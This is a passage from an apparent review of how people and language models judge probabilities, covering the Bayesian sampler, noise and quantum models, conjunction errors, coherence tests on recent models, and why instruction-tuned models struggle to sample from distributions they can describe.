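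Chance alone cannot raise the error rate above 50%, because at worst the two probabilities are equal and each judgment is equally likely to be the higher one. Rates were below this limit in the weather experiments, and between 10% and 50% in studies that had people bet on the events or made clear what "and" meant. But in some of Tversky and Kahneman's tests of the Linda problem, more than 80% of people made the error.

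Both models can exceed 50% if people treat combined events differently. Costello and Watts later assumed that people misread them more often. Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples for them, because checking two things takes longer. Suppose the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 10% and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 8%. With five samples for the first question, three for the second, and b = 1, the average judgments are

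- bank teller: (0.5 + 1)/7 = 21%
- feminist bank teller: (0.24 + 1)/5 = 25%.

Anna now gives "feminist bank teller" a higher probability than "bank teller" 66% of the time. Often no bank tellers come to mind for either question, and she then says 1/7 for "bank teller" and 1/5 for "feminist bank teller".

Huang and colleagues point out a weakness in this explanation. Stronger shrinkage raises the judged probability of a combined event only if the event's probability is below 50%. Above 50%, it lowers the judgment and makes the error less likely, but people make the error in that range too.

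Huang and colleagues also think it would be wasteful to draw a new sample for each question. As with simulated block towers, someone who reused the same samples would never commit the fallacy. Zhu and colleagues reply that people seem to remember only a summary of their samples. However, people commit the fallacy more often when they choose the likelier of two statements than when they estimate the probability of each, even though reuse should be easiest when both statements are in front of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may draw more samples when they have to give a number.

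Some conjunction errors happen because a more specific description helps people think of examples, not because of shrinkage. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", and how many had "n" as the sixth letter. People gave a higher number for "ing", even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. They could also think of "ing" words more easily. Something similar may happen with Linda, if "feminist bank teller" makes it easier to imagine someone like her working in a bank.

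### Ice on frosty days

The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice on a frosty day. Suppose 20% of days are frosty, 20% are icy and 15% are both, so 75% of frosty days are icy.

In the noise model, Anna recalls all kinds of days, picks out those she reads as frosty, and counts how many of them she reads as icy. If she misreads one case in seven, 40% of the days she picks out were not frosty, and her average answer is about 48%. In the Bayesian sampler, she recalls only frosty days and corrects the count as usual, which gives (3.75 + 1)/7, or 68%.

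Zhu and colleagues used identities to test this difference. One of them is

P(ice if frost) × P(frost) + P(ice if no frost) × P(no frost) − P(ice) = 0.

The noise model predicts an average of zero. With the numbers above, the Bayesian sampler predicts an average of about 0.04. For closely related events that are common rather than rare, the Bayesian sampler predicts a negative average.

In one experiment, 59 people answered 40 questions about English weather three times each. For "icy" and "frosty", all four identities of this kind were above zero. For "normal" and "typical", which are closely related but common, three of the four were below zero and the fourth showed no clear deviation. In another experiment, with 84 people, the researchers analysed weakly related pairs such as "cold" and "rainy". The models make almost the same predictions for these pairs, and the identities were close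 to zero.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted the models to each person's average answers:

| Model that fitted best | Icy/frosty, normal/typical | Cold/rainy, windy/cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampler | 40 people | 52 people |
| Probability theory plus noise | 18 people | 32 people |
| Raw fractions, with no shrinkage | 1 person | 0 people |

The results were less clear when the researchers fitted the models to individual answers instead of averages. The Bayesian sampler did better if people could draw no more than 17 samples. If they could draw more, the two models did about equally well in the first experiment, and the noise model fitted more people in the second.

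This evidence is more informative about how people handle "if" than about what causes shrinkage. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a noise model in which Anna recalls only frosty days and then misreads some of them would give the same average answers as the Bayesian sampler.

### What the scatter of answers reveals

Researchers can also separate misreading from correction using the *mean-variance relation*, which is how the scatter of repeated judgments of an event depends on their average.

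In the Bayesian sampler, each answer is (S + b)/(N + 2b). Only S changes from one answer to the next, and its variance is Np(1 − p). Dividing S by N + 2b divides the variance by the square of that number, so

variance = Np(1 − p) / (N + 2b)².

Researchers don't know p, the probability in the person's mind, but they can measure the average answer, m. Substituting p = (m − d)/(1 − 2d) gives

variance = m(1 − m)/N − d(1 − d)/N.

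In the noise model, m is the chance that Anna reads a sampled case as the event, so the variance is m(1 − m)/N, without the second term. In both models, answers vary most in the middle of the scale. The difference between the models is clearest for an event that never happens. With N = 5 and d = 1/7, the average answer is 14% in both models. The Bayesian sampler gives that answer every time, because S is always zero. In the noise model, the answers have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, because the number of misread cases varies.

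Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, turned this into a simple test. They plotted the variance of each person's repeated answers against m(1 − m) and fitted a straight line. The slope estimates 1/N. If the line crosses the vertical axis below zero, people corrected their answers after sampling. They applied the test to Zhu and colleagues' two experiments and two new ones, one of which asked about future events such as an early British general election:

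| Experiment | People | Estimated samples per judgment (N) | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, icy/frosty and normal/typical | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| Weather, cold/rainy and two other pairs | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 |
| Weather, new | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| Future events, new | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 |

The line crossed below zero in all four experiments. The sample sizes are close to the three to seven runs that other researchers estimated for block towers and board games. The values of b mean that people expect most probabilities to be near 0 or 1. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the same kind of prior to how often phrases like "doubtful" and "likely" occur in British texts, they got b = 0.27.

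Most other theories fail this test because they add random error of the same size to a fixed answer everywhere on the scale, so they don't predict that answers vary most in the middle. Costello and Watts's original model fails too, because it assumes that people go through all their memories each time. Answers then vary only because memories are misread, and the variance is the same for every event. In the version that Sundh and colleagues tested, people instead draw a random sample of their memories.

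The estimates are rough because each person answered each question only three times. People who remembered and repeated an earlier answer would also appear to have drawn more samples than they did. The model is also too simple to describe individual answers. With three samples and b = 0.29, the only possible answers are 8, 36, 64 and 92%, but people use far more of the scale. Zhu and colleagues assume that people add further noise when they turn their samples into a number.

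Rounding is a more serious problem. Someone whose estimates for a rare event vary between 3% and 7%, but who always rounds them to 5%, shows no scatter, which could look like a correction after sampling. Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, reanalysed Zhu and colleagues' data with models of individual answers that allow for rounding and other response habits, and found that noise in reading the samples explained the data best. This conflicts with Sundh and colleagues' result, although the two analyses used some of the same data. People may both misread their samples and correct their estimates afterwards, since misreading does not affect where the line crosses the axis. The evidence that people shrink their judgments is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why.

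### Coherence and accuracy among poker players

In the Bayesian sampler, taking more samples improves both coherence and accuracy. Suppose b is 1 and Anna increases her samples from 5 to 20. The average of the rain-and-wind identity falls from 14 percentage points to 4.5, and her typical error for an event with a 30% probability falls from 16 points to 9.5.

In the University of Warwick's poker study, coherence and accuracy rose together from novices to experts, which fits this prediction. The participants also judged probabilities in an equivalent task with an urn. The study addressed a dispute among psychologists, some of whom hold that judgments can be accurate without being coherent, and that research on incoherence is therefore weak evidence of how well people cope with the world.

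However, nobody controlled how many samples the players drew. Experts may have learned the odds of particular hands, or how to calculate them, which would improve both coherence and accuracy without extra sampling. A stronger test would give the same people more or less time for each judgment and check whether coherence and accuracy changed together.

### Similarity and quantum probability

Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda problem by *representativeness*, the idea that people judge how probable something is by how similar it is to a typical case. Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Costello and Watts describe conjunction errors that this explanation doesn't cover. People make them when they bet on one-off future events, when they judge imaginary aliens about whom they have no stereotypes, and when they judge statements about two separate people, such as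 whether Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist. Similarity may still partly explain why the error is so common in the Linda problem. Huang and colleagues, who prefer a mathematical theory, consider representativeness vague but compatible with their own account.

That account comes from *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, by Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues. It borrows the mathematics of quantum physics, in which answering one question can change the answer to the next. The simplest version represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a line. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that line, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line.

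Suppose that after reading about Linda, a person's arrow is 30° from the "feminist" line and 75° from the "bank teller" line, and that the two lines are 45° apart:

1. Judged directly, "bank teller" has a probability of cos²(75°), or 7%.
2. For "feminist bank teller", the person first considers the likelier part, "feminist", which has a probability of cos²(30°), or 75%.
3. The arrow now lies along the "feminist" line. From there, "bank teller" has a probability of cos²(45°), or 50%.
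4. The probability of both is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%.

Once a person has thought of Linda as a feminist, they can more easily imagine her as a bank teller too. The theory also explains why the order of questions can matter. In one survey, the share of people who called Bill Clinton honest depended on whether they had first answered the same question about Al Gore. A model that draws independent samples for each question cannot produce this effect, but Costello and Watts have proposed a version in which earlier questions influence which samples come to mind.

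Huang and colleagues combined quantum probabilities with a gradual process of choosing a response in a model called the *Quantum Sequential Sampler*. They tested it on a much larger set of judgments than earlier studies had used. Just before the 2020 American presidential election, 1,162 people each made 78 judgments about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. People committed the conjunction fallacy in 59% of cases. In 37% of all cases, they rated two results together as more likely than each result alone, which the original quantum theory cannot explain.

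Carelessness may cause some of these double errors. Someone who answered at random would rate the combination highest a third of the time. People who did better on a short test of careful thinking made fewer errors, which fits this explanation. But the sampling models can also produce double errors, either by chance or because they shrink the estimates for two unlikely events less than the estimate for their combination.

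The judgments that should have added up to 100% are harder to explain. People judged how likely Biden was to win a state and how likely Trump was to win it, and the two judgments added up to more than 100% on average. Across all pairs of opposite events, including combined ones, 72% of the totals were above 100%. Both sampling models predict an average of exactly 100%, since shrinkage lowers one judgment as much as it raises the other.

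Huang and Busemeyer later compared all three models and found that the Quantum Sequential Sampler best captured how errors decreased among more careful thinkers, and that both sampling models had trouble with the totals. These results support the Quantum Sequential Sampler, but the conditions favoured it. Huang and colleagues had used pilot studies to choose states that were likely to produce errors. In their 2024 paper, they also changed the Bayesian sampler to assume that people report a random value from their updated distribution instead of its average, which makes answers scatter more than in Zhu and colleagues' version.

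This change to the Bayesian sampler doesn't explain the excessive totals, though, because it leaves the average judgments the same. A sampling theory could explain them if asking about a Biden win made Biden wins easier to imagine, and asking about a Trump win did the same for Trump wins. Neither sampling model includes this effect, because both assume that a question's wording doesn't affect which cases come to mind.

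## Do language models' probability judgments deviate as people's do?

People's probability judgments deviate from probability theory in two characteristic ways. Probabilistic identities, which should equal zero, average more than zero when they add more probabilities than they subtract, and repeated answers vary most in the middle of the scale. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for both patterns in language models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. Zhu had earlier helped develop the Bayesian sampler.

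### Four models and 24 pairs of events

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 judged probabilities for 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs described the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "icy" and "snowy". The others described the state of the world by 2025, such as whether Britain and Greece would have left the European Union. For each pair, the models judged the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each one without the other. The instructions allowed only a number between 0 and 1, so the models could not reason in writing first.

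All four models deviated from the identities in the same way as people. The balanced identities averaged close to zero, those with one extra plus sign averaged higher, and those with two averaged highest. When the researchers asked each question five times at temperature 1, the variance of the answers formed an inverted U, peaking around 0.5. In the larger model of each family, the identities were closer to zero, the answers varied less, and there was less shrinkage. Zhu and Griffiths concluded that these patterns are inherent in models that learn by predicting the next word.

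### Predicting text as Bayesian inference

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the Bayesian sampler and a rival model, "probability theory plus noise", fit the results equally well. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because predicting text can amount to Bayesian inference.

Suppose a network learns from weather diaries kept in many towns. Each town has its own rate of rain, and all rates are equally common. The network has to predict the next word after "wet, wet, dry, wet, wet". The best prediction weights every possible rate by its posterior probability after these five days and takes the average, which gives "wet" a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%. This is also what the Bayesian sampler would answer after five samples with b = 1. A network that predicts the diaries well must come close to 71%, even if nothing inside it represents a rate of rain. In general,

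p(next word | text) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | text) dθ,

where θ is the hidden rate. According to a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, predictions can take this form if the order of the words carries no information, as with the wet and dry days.

Applying the diary result to a question about Greece requires three assumptions. The first is that order doesn't matter, which is false for words in a sentence. Zhu and Griffiths accept this but think the assumption is a useful approximation at the level of meaning. The second is that a model writes down θ. In the diary, 71% is the probability that the next word is "wet", but the models in the experiment had to write a number, and the theorem does not imply that this number is θ.

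The third assumption is that the most probable answer is close to the average of the posterior distribution. In the diary example, the average is 71%, but the most probable rate is 4/5, or 80%, which is the raw fraction without any shrinkage. So a model that always wrote the most probable value would not show the pattern that the argument is meant to explain. The argument works better at temperature 1, where many answers would average about 71%.

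Even then, the scatter has a different cause. Anna's answers vary because she recalls different days each time, whereas a model's vary because a program picks tokens at random. If the model wrote each value of θ with its posterior probability, the scatter would measure the model's uncertainty about θ, and converting that scatter into a number of samples would be a mistake. Lowering the temperature also reduces the scatter. Under the Bayesian sampler, this would imply that the model had drawn more samples, when only the setting has changed.

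### Other ways to get the same patterns

Zhu and Griffiths point out that a model that always answered 0.5 would also deviate from the identities much as people do. The balanced identities would equal 0, those with one extra plus sign would equal 0.5, and those with two extra plus signs would equal 1. Zhu and Griffiths reply that neither people nor models give the same answer to every question, but a model that answered 0.5 only some of the time could still produce the pattern. If it answered 0.5 on 30% of occasions and otherwise gave a coherent probability p, its average answer would be 0.7p + 0.15, which is exactly what the Bayesian sampler predicts for d = 0.15.

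The pull could also be upwards instead of towards the middle. A model that overestimated every event's probability by 10 percentage points would get 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on the three kinds of identity. Researchers can distinguish this from shrinkage by asking for the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it will not. The two answers add up to 100% on average if the model shrinks its judgments, and to 120% if it overestimates everything by this much. Zhu and Griffiths did not ask for the second probability.

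The scatter does rule out the model that answers 0.5 on 30% of occasions. Its answers about an impossible event would be a mix of 0 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 23 points, while its answers about an event with a probability of 0.5 would not vary at all, so its scatter would follow the opposite of an inverted U.

However, an inverted U is weak evidence for any particular theory, because the scale partly forces it. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number itself, so if the answers average m, their squares average at most m. The variance is the average square minus m², so

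variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m).

Answers that average 50% can have a standard deviation of up to 50 points, but the standard deviation of answers that average 5% cannot exceed 22 points, and the limit falls to zero at the ends of the scale. Any process whose answers vary in the middle of the scale and approach 0 or 1 for some events must therefore produce some sort of arch, whether the answers come from people or language models.

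The exact shape of the relationship between the variance and the average answer is more informative. The sampling models predict an arch well below the limit, at about a fifth of it for five samples. In the Bayesian sampler, the variance also reaches zero before the average reaches 0 or 1. If a model instead added random error of the same spread to every answer and cut off anything outside the scale, its variance would be level across the middle and drop only near the ends. Five repeats are too few to distinguish these patterns for any single event, since a variance estimated from five answers is typically off by about 70%. With open models, researchers could avoid this problem by reading the whole answer distribution from the token probabilities.

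A preference for round numbers could produce an arch too. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the probabilities that two open models assigned to possible answers when rating their confidence from 0 to 100. Among the five most likely tokens, multiples of five held 92% of the probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94% for Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 20, the shares fell to 67% and 70%. The numbers people like to use are also closer together near the ends of the scale, so a model's answers will scatter much less when they vary between 0.01 and 0.05 than when they vary between 0.4 and 0.6. A model that rarely gives an answer below 0.05 will also overestimate rare events.

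Models may have learned this preference from people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how speakers often say 50 when they mean 47, and use round numbers to show that they don't know the exact value. Models could likewise have learned the whole pattern of deviations by imitating human estimates in the training text. Larger models predict text better, so they should then imitate people's errors more faithfully. But the larger models made smaller errors, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, although they might be better at imitating careful writers.

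Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference with a prior | List 1 wet day out of 5 in the prompt, then 10 out of 50 | The estimate falls from about 29% to 21% (with b = 1), because more evidence outweighs the prior |
| General overestimation | Ask about an event and its opposite | The two answers add up to more than 100% |
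| Round numbers | Ask for the probability on an unusual scale, such as 0 to 37 | The deviations change along with the numbers available |
| Imitation of people | Train a small model on artificial diaries that contain no human estimates | The deviations disappear |

The first of these tests is the most direct, but a positive result would need careful interpretation, because a capable model may simply be applying the formula for estimating a rate from a few cases.

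### Newer models and the law of total probability

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and the best current models contradict themselves much less. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X if z),

where z runs over the possible states of something unknown. It is the same rule that Zhu and colleagues used to test people's judgments about ice on frosty days.

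In one test item, news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt lists how often each source has been right, but not whether it is careful or careless. For one source, a gazette, the correct probability of being careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. Its overall chance of closing is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

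Each model answered each of these questions in a separate conversation, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. Potash then compared the model's direct answer for the plant with the answer rebuilt from the parts. Other items described a machine fault with three possible causes, or a claim that was true only if several smaller claims all were. Some items gave every number, and others used only words such as "usually".

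A gap between the two answers might come from the wording of the questions. To check this, Potash asked some items in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the gap is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, the model is unstable. If it stays the same, the model's judgments really are inconsistent. The size of this persistent part is

√(average of r̄² − σ²/3),

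where r̄ is an item's average gap over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. Subtracting a third of σ² removes the noise that remains in an average of three.

Except in the first column of results, the gaps below are in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%, and a gap of 0.1 near the middle is about 2.5 percentage points. A positive lean means the direct answers were higher on average than the rebuilt ones.

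| Model | Average gap, percentage points | Persistent gap | Noise from rewording | Lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
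| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap was statistically clear for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was small. These estimates are rough because they rest on 57 items. Averaging several answers would help GLM more than Gemini, because GLM's gaps mostly came from rewording. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

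When the items about sources and machine faults gave every number, so that the answer was a plain calculation, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest for multi-part claims stated only in words, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but they differ from the others in many other ways. A comparison within each model is more informative. When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers to that wording were no more or less coherent than its answers to the others.

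In every model, direct answers that disagreed more with the rebuilt ones tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly automatic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

### Is it shrinkage?

Small gaps do not by themselves show that a model has no shrinkage. Suppose a model shrinks every judgment by the formula (1 − 2d)p + d, and the unknown has two states. Working through the algebra gives

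direct answer − rebuilt answer = d(1 − 2d) × [2P(X) − P(X if state 1) − P(X if state 2)].

If a model had d = 1/7, its direct answer for the textile plant would be 36.2% and its rebuilt answer 34.9%. This 1.3-point gap is smaller than GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap, even though the hypothetical model would be overestimating the plant's chance of closing by more than five points. The same shrinkage would move the identities with extra plus signs much more, by 14 or 29 points.

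The direction of the gaps is better evidence. In the formula, d affects the size of the gap, but only the item determines whether it is positive or negative. Two models that both shrink their judgments should therefore have gaps in the same direction on the same items. On the claims with several parts that used only words, DeepSeek's gap was +0.19 and Gemini's was −0.32, so this simple shrinkage cannot explain both. A fuller test would check whether the formula predicts the direction of each model's gap on each item.

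Models also give some answers that are too extreme for the Bayesian sampler. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. After learning that one of them had performed surgery, both models updated about as well as people do. But in at least 99% of trials they put the proportion of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, an answer the Bayesian sampler's correction never allows. Question order also affected the models more than it affected people. When Claude judged the proportions first, it was certain in all 210 trials that the person who had performed surgery was the doctor. When it judged them last, its typical answer was 95%.

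Not all incoherence comes from random variation, either. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities, like the bettor who exploits Carla's judgments of a coin. This profit ranged from 0.2% of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2.

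GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats to 95% of the questions, so averaging its answers made them only slightly more coherent. In one especially incoherent case, it gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.3%, which add up to 78.3%, but gave the combined range 81.7%. Shrinkage would instead make the parts add up to more than the whole.

Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt removed almost all of the incoherence. A person who reused the same mental samples for every question would also be coherent, but a simpler explanation for the model is that its context contained all the questions and its earlier answers, so it could produce numbers that added up.

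### Linda and her relatives

Early language models were bad at judging the probability of combined events. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 answered that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), GPT-3.5 made the same kind of error in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 people.

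Newer models' probability judgments seldom deviate as people's do. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no conjunction errors on its English questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made them 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But when the evidence in a scenario became gradually stronger or weaker, the same five models' estimates moved in the wrong direction in 28 to 33% of cases.

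A model may also pass the Linda problem because the problem is famous. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text. Jev got a well-known version of the problem right all 500 times and an edited version wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. Over 30 new scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time.

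Chance errors from small samples would make answers to the same question vary, but Jev was always right in 11 of the 30 scenarios and always wrong in nine. In two others, it went from always wrong to always right when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. So its choices depend heavily on a question's wording and layout. Jev is not a general assistant, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often assistants make this mistake. But the difference between its results on the familiar and edited problems is a reason to distrust tests that use only famous examples.

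Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found another inconsistency in Jev. Jev sorted questions and requests into specific categories, and separately into the broad categories that contain them. The probabilities of the specific categories within each broad category should add up to the broad category's probability, but the average total variation distance between these sums and the broad probabilities was 0.22 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

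### GPT-5 and the election questions

The most direct comparison with people comes from Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They gave GPT-5 the questions that Huang and colleagues had asked people about Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning particular states in 2020. There were 553 sessions, and in each one GPT-5 played a real participant of a given age, gender, education and home state:

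| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" judged likelier than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these errors in which it was judged likelier than both | 37% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 100% for a Biden win plus a Trump win | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

GPT-5 put Trump 84 points ahead in Montana and Biden 39 points ahead in Michigan, so it did not achieve this by answering 50% to everything. It also didn't just repeat the election result, because it put Trump ahead in Georgia, which Biden won.

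However, the comparison favored GPT-5 in two ways. The instructions asked for first impressions, but by default GPT-5 reasons before it answers. It could also see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so while answering them it could see all its earlier answers. After giving Biden 35% in Ohio, it only had to subtract that from 100 to get Trump's chances.

Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 behaves like the simplest quantum model of judgment, in which "A and B" can be judged more probable than one of its parts but never both. They also point out that GPT-5 sessions with more "and" errors had more "or" errors, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. They caution that GPT-5 may have made too few errors for the pattern to mean much.

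Correct arithmetic could also explain the link between the two errors, without a quantum model. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). Suppose GPT-5 gives A 70% and B 40%, and then gives "A and B" 45%, which is too high because it is 5 points more than B. If it follows the rule, it must give "A or B" 65%, which is too low because it is 5 points less than A. A model that gets one judgment wrong and correctly calculates the other from it will therefore make both errors, and they will be the same size.

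### Totals above 100%

The probabilities people gave for a Biden win and a Trump win added up to more than 100%, which neither sampling model can explain. Many language models also give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability that a good outcome would happen and the probability that it would not. The two answers added up to between 104 and 117% on average for 14 of the models, and to less than 100% for the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (92%). When a scenario stated the probability, all the models repeated it correctly.

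Cho and Koshiyama call totals above 100% optimism, but a model can also exceed 100% by overestimating whatever it is asked about. GPT-5.4-mini gave the good outcomes an average probability of 57% and the bad ones 56%. That looks more like the general overestimation Huang and colleagues found in people than like optimism.

The direction of this bias depends on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after that training and found that the total fell in all five pairs of Qwen models and rose in all four pairs of Llama models, going from 66% to 107% in the smallest Llama model. For two of the Llama pairs, only about 60% of the model's answers before that training were in a usable format, so the size of those changes is uncertain. But if models that learned by predicting text can end up with totals on either side of 100%, a prior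 acquired from predicting text cannot fully explain how their judgments deviate.

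## Can a language model draw samples from a distribution it can describe?

According to sampling theories, possible outcomes come to people's minds roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. A language model that judged by sampling would also have to produce answers roughly in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. The simplest test is to describe a distribution to a model, ask for one random draw from it, and repeat the request in many separate conversations. A model that always gives the same answer is failing to do what this prompt asks, whereas with an ordinary question it may just be giving its best answer.

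Researchers compare the draws with the target by total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |share of draws that equal x − target probability of x|,

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. Suppose the target is A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. A model that answers A in 150 of 200 calls has a distance of ½ × (0.05 + 0.05), or 0.05. One that always answers A has a distance of 0.30.

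### Forty-two, again and again

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran this test mainly on GPT-4o, with 200 calls per condition at temperature 1. With the 70/30 target, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. With the probabilities swapped, it answered B all 200 times, so the instruction affected only which answer it repeated.

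Models did little better when asked for plain random choices. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it picked 37 more than half the time. It picked 7 in 97% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips.

The average distance over five targets was 0.52. Naming the bias in the prompt, giving examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.43 at best. But when GPT-4o wrote out the probabilities and a program drew 200 samples from them, the distance was 0.03, about what a perfect sampler would get with so few draws. Asking for a list of 20 draws in one reply worked equally well.

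Describing these distributions was easy because GPT-4o only had to copy the numbers from the prompts. An opinion survey was a harder test. Researchers who use models to predict surveys often describe an imaginary respondent's age, sex, race, education, income and party, ask the model to answer as that person, and repeat this for many respondents. When Jang and colleagues did this with 100 imaginary respondents and 100 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, the average distance from the real answers was 0.46. The average distance was 0.22 when they instead asked GPT-4o once per question how the public's answers would be distributed.

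GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57% of the respondent-question pairs that the researchers checked. This consistency is a problem because each description fits many people who disagree with one another, even though any one of them would usually repeat her answer. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions between calls reduced the distance to 0.36, but matching the descriptions to Pew's actual respondents did not help.

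### What instruction tuning changes

Models are better at sampling before their developers turn them into assistants. Jang and colleagues compared three models with their instruction-tuned versions on five targets:

| Model | Distance before instruction tuning | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The developers of another model, OLMo-2, released a copy from each stage of training, so the researchers could see when the distance grew. It was 0.24 after the model had learned to predict text, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences and 0.44 after training on answers that a program can check. The amount of training alone does not explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 with a great deal of extra training on computer code had a distance of only 0.17.

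The untuned models had an advantage in the first comparison because their prompts included three worked examples. So in another experiment, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and gradually moved Qwen2.5's weights from the untuned version to the tuned one. The distance rose from 0.20 to 0.46, and then to 0.52 when they moved the weights a quarter further in the same direction. This is good evidence that instruction tuning itself causes much of the problem, at least in small models.

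Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated each number's probability directly from the token probabilities, which avoided the noise of repeated calls. Instruction tuning made the choice of a random number less even in all 15 pairs of models. When Gemma 3 4B chose among the numbers 1 to 30, its distance from an even choice rose from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after, almost the maximum possible, and the tuned model gave 17 with a probability of nearly 1.

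Tuned models almost never chose the lowest or highest number in the range, and they mostly avoided multiples of ten. Untuned models chose multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict. Training on answers that people like might create this pattern, since people see numbers like 17, but not numbers like 50, as random. Ansari did not test that explanation.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

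Raising the temperature looks like the obvious remedy. It fails because the tuned model's scores for the possible answers are too far apart. With the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's score for A was 14.75 higher than its score for B. By the temperature formula, the odds of A against B are

exp(14.75/τ).

At temperature 1 these odds are about 2.5 million to one. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows for this model, they are still about 1,600 to one. A temperature of about 17 would give the right odds of 7 to 3, but it would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens likely. For another target, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, a temperature of about 7 would give the right odds between the two most likely answers, so no single setting would work for both targets.

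Temperature also cannot change which answer is most likely. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small Qwen2.5 model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Lowering the temperature would move that probability towards 100% and raising it would move the probability towards 50%, but no temperature would make heads rare.

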